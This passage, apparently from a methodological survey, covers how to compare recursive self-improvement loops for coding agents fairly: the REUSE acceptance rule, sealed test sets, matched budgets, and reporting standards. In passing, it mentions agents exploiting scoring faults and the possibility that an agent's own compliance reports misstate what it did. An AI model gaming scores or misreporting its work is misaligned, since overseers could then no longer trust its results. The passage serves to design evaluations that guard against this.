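Using fresh tasks in every round would prevent most overfitting, but few benchmarks have enough tasks. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, therefore designed a rule called REUSE that lets a loop use the same evaluation tasks repeatedly. For tasks that a system either passes or fails, it works like this:

1. Before the search, researchers draw a random set of evaluation tasks that played no part in development.
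2. In each round, the improver proposes K candidates, and each candidate attempts all the evaluation tasks.
3. For each candidate, the rule looks only at tasks where either the candidate or the current system succeeded and the other failed. It calculates how likely an equally good candidate would be to win at least that many by coin toss.
4. A candidate passes if this probability is below a threshold. If several pass, the one with the largest measured gain replaces the current system.
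5. The improver learns only which candidate won, if any. It never sees the scores or the results on individual tasks.

The threshold gets stricter during the run. In round t, after p earlier acceptances, the allowed chance of error for each candidate is

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)],

where α is the allowed chance of error for the whole run. The rule uses part of δ for the coin-toss test and the rest to calculate a lower limit on the size of the improvement.

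The term C(t − 1, p) × K^p counts the possible histories of decisions with p acceptances. The improver sees only those decisions, so the evaluation tasks can influence its next proposals only through that history. Sun and colleagues make the threshold strict enough to cover every possible history. With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change in the run is a real improvement on the wider population of tasks.

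The guarantee has two main assumptions. The first is that the evaluation tasks are a random sample from that population, chosen independently of the starting system and the development data. The second is that the improver receives only the decisions from the evaluation. A loop like the DGM's, which takes ideas from the logs of failed tasks, would need separate development tasks for that purpose.

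The rule also needs a large evaluation set. Suppose α is 0.05, each round has eight candidates, and half of δ goes to the coin-toss test. In the first round, a candidate that loses no tasks must win at least 11. By round 100, after three acceptances, such a candidate must win at least 53. A loop with 60 evaluation tasks would then accept almost nothing. Even with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a candidate that differed from the current agent on 100 tasks would have to win 89 of them, a net gain of about 16 points.

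Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a much cheaper problem, in which a Qwen model adjusted an ordinary machine-learning program that classifies types of forest. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round. A separate set of 50,000 examples showed whether each accepted change was a real improvement. These are the results of 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples:

| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted per run | False acceptances in all 30 runs | True improvement (points) |
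|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the candidates, if it beats the current system | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Population of top scorers | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Search modeled on the DGM | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 |
| Ordinary 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% divided equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

With the worst rule, 20.7% of the accepted changes were false. REUSE accepted no false changes in these runs or in another 30 runs with 10,000 examples.

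The experiment gives less support to REUSE's treatment of histories. Dividing the 5% equally among all tests also produced no false acceptances, even though this rule ignores the improver's ability to adapt to earlier decisions. REUSE probably achieved a larger improvement because its threshold is more generous in the early rounds, when big improvements are easiest to find.

False acceptances did little harm in this experiment. Taking the best candidate led to 75 of them, but the final program was as good as REUSE's. REUSE is therefore most useful when people need to trust each individual change. This experiment doesn't show whether REUSE would work as well for an agent that rewrites its own code, where one test can take hours and a bad change can affect all later ones.

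### Why reused tests sometimes do little harm

Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues cite studies of ImageNet and Kaggle competitions that found less overfitting than worst-case theory allows. The forest experiment fits this pattern. After 200 rounds of selecting the best candidate, scores on the reused evaluation set overstated the final improvement by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and by 0.15 points with 10,000. The true improvement was about 7 points in both cases.

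These results are less reassuring for self-improving agents, because two differences make it easier for them to overfit to the test. Their development sets are often much smaller, with 60 tasks in several of the coding experiments. ImageNet also limited how often teams could test their answers, while a self-improving agent may test dozens of versions and read a detailed record of every failure.

Overfitting can change how methods rank because it may inflate some scores more than others. In the *RRSI* experiment, the evolved harness with the lowest score on the search tasks had the highest average on the other benchmarks.

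## What would a rigorous comparison protocol require?

Researchers would have to fix the claim, the conditions and the analysis before the first run, give every method the same budget and equal tuning, and hold back the final test until the end. The main standards proposed in 2026 cover much of this, including held-out tests and equal budgets, but not equal tuning.

### The steps in order

1. State the claim, including the kind of task, the model, the budget and the smallest difference that would matter.
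2. Fix the model version, prompts, starting system and search space, and use the same ones for every method. If a method needs its own prompt, count the work of writing it as tuning.
3. Name the unit of the budget, and record tokens, dollars and hours as well.
4. Give every method, including the baselines, the same tuning allowance on tasks that appear nowhere else in the experiment.
5. Choose the baselines: independent sampling, the tuned starting system, the same loop with a frozen improver, and the strongest rival. Rerun the rival, after checking that it can still reproduce its published result.
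6. Set the number of loop runs from the smallest difference that matters and the expected variation between runs.
7. Seal the final test and write down the planned analysis.
8. Run every method, and freeze one final system per run before anyone opens the test.
9. Check that the winning programs really do the task, using checks the loop has never seen.
10. Publish the logs, including failures, abandoned runs and every human intervention.

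The order matters because late choices can favor one side. For example, someone who picks the baselines after seeing the results can leave out the one that beat the self-improving system.

### Locking the plan

*SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents plan a year of experiments, froze its sample size, statistical tests, prompts, models and code before the main run. The software would not start unless 167 files matched their recorded fingerprints. The team also recorded a salted hash of the test's random seed, a fingerprint that hides the seed but lets anyone check later that it hasn't changed. These checks did not cover the planning documents themselves, whose fingerprints the team recorded only afterwards.

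"Pre-registered" can mean less than readers expect. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), it means that the researchers saved a timestamped plan in their own code repository. They disclose this, and also that they made some later design changes after seeing held-out results. A private repository is better than nothing, but its owners can edit its history or never publish a plan that failed. A copy in a public registry avoids both problems.

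The plan should also state what each possible result would mean. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compares a multi-agent system with a single agent on tax cases. The researchers tuned the single agent on development cases only, and gave it a longer prompt to bring its token use close to the multi-agent system's. The single agent still scored 6.5 points lower, but they reported the result as inconclusive, following a rule they had written in advance for gaps that small on 40 test cases. Without the rule, they could easily have presented the gap as a win for the multi-agent system.

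Sometimes a plan has to change. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), which compares language models on a new strategy game, lists every change to its plan with the date. If a batch of games needs rerunning, the researchers rerun the whole batch and report both results, so they can't keep only the better one.

### Counting costs and failures

A budget can only be enforced if usage is measured accurately, so it makes sense to test the measurements with a few cheap runs first. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), a trial run showed that rereading stored prompts made up 59% of the cost. The job scheduler's records also captured less than half of the computing time. The researchers fixed both problems before the main experiment.

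The protocol also needs a rule for how to count failed attempts. In *MELD* (2026), a system for scientific discovery, a program that crashes or runs out of time still uses one of the method's scored attempts. The evaluation rules in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) forbid researchers from dropping failed seeds. But the robot study reruns any episode that ends in an infrastructure fault and never counts it as a failure.

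Both approaches are reasonable, but it can be hard to tell what caused a failure. A disk may be full because of a server fault or because the agent filled it. One solution is to have someone who doesn't know which method produced the run judge the cause, and to publish a list of all reruns.

Human help can be just as hard to see. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop in which people made about two repairs to the harness for every skill change the loop accepted. In *RSI-Env*, the agent must keep a journal of its ideas, tests and failures, and report any accidental contact with protected test material. Such a journal is useful, but under the rules in *The Agentic Scientist*, a system's own reports rightly do not count as proof that it complied, so researchers also need logs that the agent cannot edit.

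The final programs also need checking. In the materials study, all eight agents in a checked group reproduced their headline value, while one of eight did in an unchecked group.

### A worked design for two coding agents

Suppose a team has built loop A and wants to know whether it produces better coding agents than loop B, the strongest existing rival. Both loops rewrite the harness of the same starting agent, and the model stays fixed. The claim is that A's final agents solve more software-repair tasks than B's on average when each run costs $500. The smallest difference the team cares about is 5 percentage points.

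All the figures in this design are assumed except the $500, which is what Meng and colleagues allowed for most runs in RSIGym. It covers everything in a run, including failed proposals and tests of candidates. There are six arms with 16 runs each:

| Arm | How it improves the starting agent |
|---|---|
| Loop A | The full loop |
| Loop B | The full loop |
| A, frozen | Loop A, but the original improver makes every change |
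| B, frozen | Loop B, but the original improver makes every change |
| Independent sampling | The model proposes many separate changes, and the best one wins |
| Tuned start | An ordinary tuning program adjusts the starting agent's settings |

The tasks come in three sets, drawn from different software projects:

- 100 tuning tasks. In each short tuning run, 60 of them guide the search and 40 score the result.
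- 60 development tasks, which guide the main runs.
- 400 sealed tasks for the final test. Each final agent attempts each task once.

Each arm has $2,000 for tuning, split into 20 short runs of $100 each, and $8,000 for its main runs. The frozen versions get their own tuning budget because the best settings for a full loop may not suit its frozen version.

The number of runs depends on two kinds of variation. If σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same loop, and τ is how much the gap between the loops varies from task to task, then

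(standard error of A − B)² = 2σ²/n + τ²/T,

where n is the number of runs per loop and T is the number of test tasks. With σ = 4 points, τ = 20 points, n = 16 and T = 400, this is 2 + 1 = 3, so the standard error is about 1.7 points. That gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

The simpler rule, n ≈ 16σ²/δ², would give only about ten runs, because it treats the test tasks as fixed. If the claim is about repair tasks in general, the standard error could not fall below 2.6 points with only 60 test tasks, however many times the team ran the loops.

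If σ, the spread between runs, turns out larger than 4, the team will need more runs. Someone outside the team could check this after eight runs of each loop, without revealing which loop is ahead. Adding runs because the first results look promising would raise the chance of a false positive.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing B's published result | 2 runs × $3,000 | $6,000 |
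| Tuning | 6 arms × 20 short runs × $100 | $12,000 |
| Main runs | 6 arms × 16 runs × $500 | $48,000 |
| Final test | 44,800 attempts × $0.20 | $8,960 |
| Engineers' time | 150 hours × $100 | $15,000 |
| Total | | $89,960 |

The final test includes 16 attempts at each task by the starting agent, so that its score is as reliable as the others.

### What each result would support

The main result is the average score of A's 16 final agents minus the average score of B's. The team calculates a 95% interval by repeatedly resampling both the runs and the tasks. With the assumed variation, the interval would extend about 3.5 points on either side of the measured difference.

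The six secondary comparisons are of each loop with its frozen version and with the two simple baselines. Making six comparisons requires a stricter threshold for each, so a true difference would need to be between 6 and 7 points to have the same 80% chance of detection. If a final agent exploits a scoring fault, its run stays in the average and scores zero on the affected tasks.

| Result | What the team could claim |
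|---|---|
| The whole interval for A − B is above zero | A produces better repair agents than B on average, with this model and budget |
| The interval includes zero and stays between −5 and 5 | Any difference is too small to matter to the team |
| The interval includes zero and extends past 5 or −5 | Nothing about which loop is better |
| A beats B, but not both simple baselines | A is the better of the two loops, but may be no better than a simpler search |
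| A beats both simple baselines, but not its frozen version | A is a better use of $500 than a simple search, with no evidence that changing the improver helps |
| A beats its frozen version | Letting the improver change helps over a whole run |

None of these results would show that A's later improvers are better than its original one. To find out, the team can add a fairly cheap swap test. In the frozen arm, the original improver has already worked on the starting agent 16 times, with $500 each time. The team only has to give each of A's 16 final improvers the same starting agent and budget, and hold that improver fixed too. This adds $9,280, including the final tests. The final improvers must not have access to their old code or records, or they could copy finished features into the starting agent.

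Liu and colleagues recommend separately reporting the cost of building an improver, which here is $500 for the run that produced it. A claim that the better improver also helps create its own successor needs another control. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes a test in which the improver revises itself twice, once with everything it has learned and once with only its earlier knowledge. The revision that uses everything it has learned must produce better results than both the other revision and the unrevised improver.

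### A version for a small laboratory

A useful comparison can use far less compute. The reduced design below uses a small model and shorter runs, and drops the two frozen arms. Its figures are also assumptions.

| | Full design | Reduced design |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | 6 | 4 |
| Runs per arm | 16 | 6 |
| Budget per run | $500 | $50 |
| Tuning per arm | $2,000 | $200 |
| Sealed test tasks | 400 | 100 |
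| Cost per test attempt | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| True difference it would usually detect | 5 points | About 9 points |
| Cost without engineers' time | $74,960 | $2,150 |

The laboratory couldn't claim that one loop is slightly better than the other, that changing the improver helps, or that the ranking holds for stronger models or longer runs. Because it hasn't reproduced B's published result, it should describe a win over B as a win over its own setup of B.

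The protocol should keep both simple baselines, since they add only about $1,000 and show whether either loop is worth running. For the sealed test, it could use tasks published after the model's training cutoff and open them only once.

Some studies already work at about this scale. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex in three runs each. A run ends after 30 experiments or one hour. Both agents start from the same minimal program, neither can edit the scoring code, and a saved version of every experiment lets others replay the run. The study sets both agents to "high" reasoning effort but doesn't treat the two settings as equal amounts of computation. A run in *MELD* takes about nine hours on four A100 GPUs, so comparing two methods with three runs each would take about 216 GPU-hours, or about $430 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

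### The reporting standard of Chen and colleagues

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues turned the five claims they distinguish into a reporting standard. A study that claims only a better product has to meet only the requirements in the standard's first two rows.

| Claim | Always report | Report when relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim | The claim and its scope; how the loop's scores and the final scores were produced; how the team chose the checkpoint; candidates, seeds and cost | Changes to the evaluator, with scores on a fixed reference; human repairs |
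| Better product | Final and starting systems on unused tasks; how the final grader relates to the loop's judge | A baseline with a matched budget, if the loop gets credit for the gain; a control for lucky selection, if there were many candidates; checks on any model used as the final judge |
| Accumulating gains | Outside scores at rounds chosen in advance, with development scores for the same rounds | The number of rounds the claim covers |
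| Repeatable gains | Two or more full loop runs, their spread, and the quantity they estimate | The number of runs needed for the stated precision |
| Better improver | A swap test with matched budgets, and the uncertainty of the result | Comparisons with a frozen improver, as supporting evidence |
| Compounding gains | Repeated swap tests, their total cost, and the quantity claimed to grow, such as the gain per unit of cost | |

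This keeps the standard affordable for small laboratories, but it has two gaps for anyone who wants to rank methods. It includes checks on language models that act as judges but none on ordinary scoring programs, even though faulty scoring programs have given methods large false leads. It also checks only that nobody chose hyperparameters on the final test, so a team could try 50 settings for its own loop, leave the rival at its defaults, and still satisfy every row.

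### Where the proposals agree

According to Chen and colleagues, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes sealed tests, scheduled checkpoints, repeated runs, controls with matched resources, and swap tests. Another 2026 survey, *Diving into Reliable Self-Evolving Agents*, matches outside checks to the part of the system that changes.

Han and colleagues grade evidence from L0, a change that lasts only for the current task, to L3, a verified gain in the improver. L3 requires the same starting systems, matched resources and independent tests. The final test must also use frozen systems and give no feedback to the loop. In their roadmap, Liu and colleagues add that researchers should report which feedback the system could see at each revision.

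Gideoni and colleagues, writing about code evolution rather than self-improvement, recommend giving every method the same model, expert advice and search space. For noisy tasks, they also suggest a final test of at least 300 questions, with repeated questions counting toward the total.

The table compares the requirements that each source lists.

| Source | Held-out test | Repeated loop runs | Matched budgets | Swap test | Same prompts and search space | Equal tuning |
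|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | For claims of repeatability | For some claims | For claims about the improver | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues, as Chen and colleagues describe it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Han and colleagues, level L3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gideoni and colleagues | Yes | No, but repeated tests of finished programs | Used in their experiments | No | Yes | No |

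The proposals agree most on testing with new tasks. The four about self-improvement also agree that claiming one improver is better than another requires giving both the same starting system and budget.

Equal tuning is probably missing because these four mainly address whether a system improved itself. Answering that requires comparing the system with its own earlier versions, which usually share most of its settings. Uneven tuning matters more when researchers rank one loop against another or against a simpler method.

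A matched budget covers tuning only if it includes all the work on each method before the reported run, but budgets usually start with that run. Stating a separate tuning allowance removes the ambiguity.

### Who could keep the tasks sealed?

In *RSI-Env*, a controller outside the agent runs the formal tests, and the agent is forbidden to look for their questions, answers or files. This helps hide the tests from the agent but not from researchers who run the controller themselves, so a test shared by competing teams needs an outside custodian.

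An AI company could afford to run the comparison, but it would have a conflict of interest if its own models or agents took part. University researchers ran ImageNet successfully, but they might struggle to pay for new tasks every year. An independent institute with long-term public or charitable funding seems the best choice, provided its staff don't compete.

The tasks are a major expense. If each takes two hours to write and check at $100 an hour, 400 tasks would cost $80,000, almost as much as the whole worked design. If ten comparisons shared one set, the cost would fall to $8,000 each. That saving is a strong practical argument for a common test, though the custodian would have to limit how often each team can enter.

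Teams could submit their final agents as code, so the custodian wouldn't need to run every loop. The custodian could test the agents without internet access and return only the scores. To check that an agent came from the loop its builders describe, the custodian could repeat a few randomly chosen runs. A team that had improved its agents by hand would risk much worse results in the repeated runs. Repeating two of loop A's 16 runs would cost $1,000.

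Tasks can also leak through commercial models, because each task passes through the model provider's servers. The provider could store the tasks, and they might end up in a later model's training data. The custodian could require the provider to agree to delete them, or use open-weight models on its own machines. The custodian could also publish a salted hash of the test set in advance, as *SlowLab* did for its seed, to prove that it hadn't changed the tasks after seeing the entries.

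### Could teams optimize against the protocol itself?

Sealed tasks prevent memorization, but teams could still design their loops around the other conditions. If every run costs $500 and every task is a software repair, the winner may be a loop that does well only under those conditions. Liu and colleagues warn that new tasks can leave shortcuts in place when the rest of the test stays the same.

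The custodian could therefore keep the procedure fixed and change the conditions. After the teams submit their loops, it could draw the budget from a range such as $200 to $1,000, choose the model from a published list, and add an unannounced kind of task. A loop would then have to work well across many conditions. This would also reduce the advantage of months of unrecorded tuning before the contest, which a formal allowance can't undo.

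Changing the conditions makes scores from different years hard to compare. Rerunning two or three earlier loops each year would help, since new and old loops would then be scored on the same tasks. The reruns would add to the cost, and would eventually become impossible for some loops as the models they depend on are withdrawn.

Some optimization against the protocol would be harmless or even useful. For example, a loop designed to solve unfamiliar repair tasks at low cost is close to what many users want. Without a shared protocol, each team would choose its own tasks, budget and baselines, which makes it much easier to favor one method, even unintentionally.
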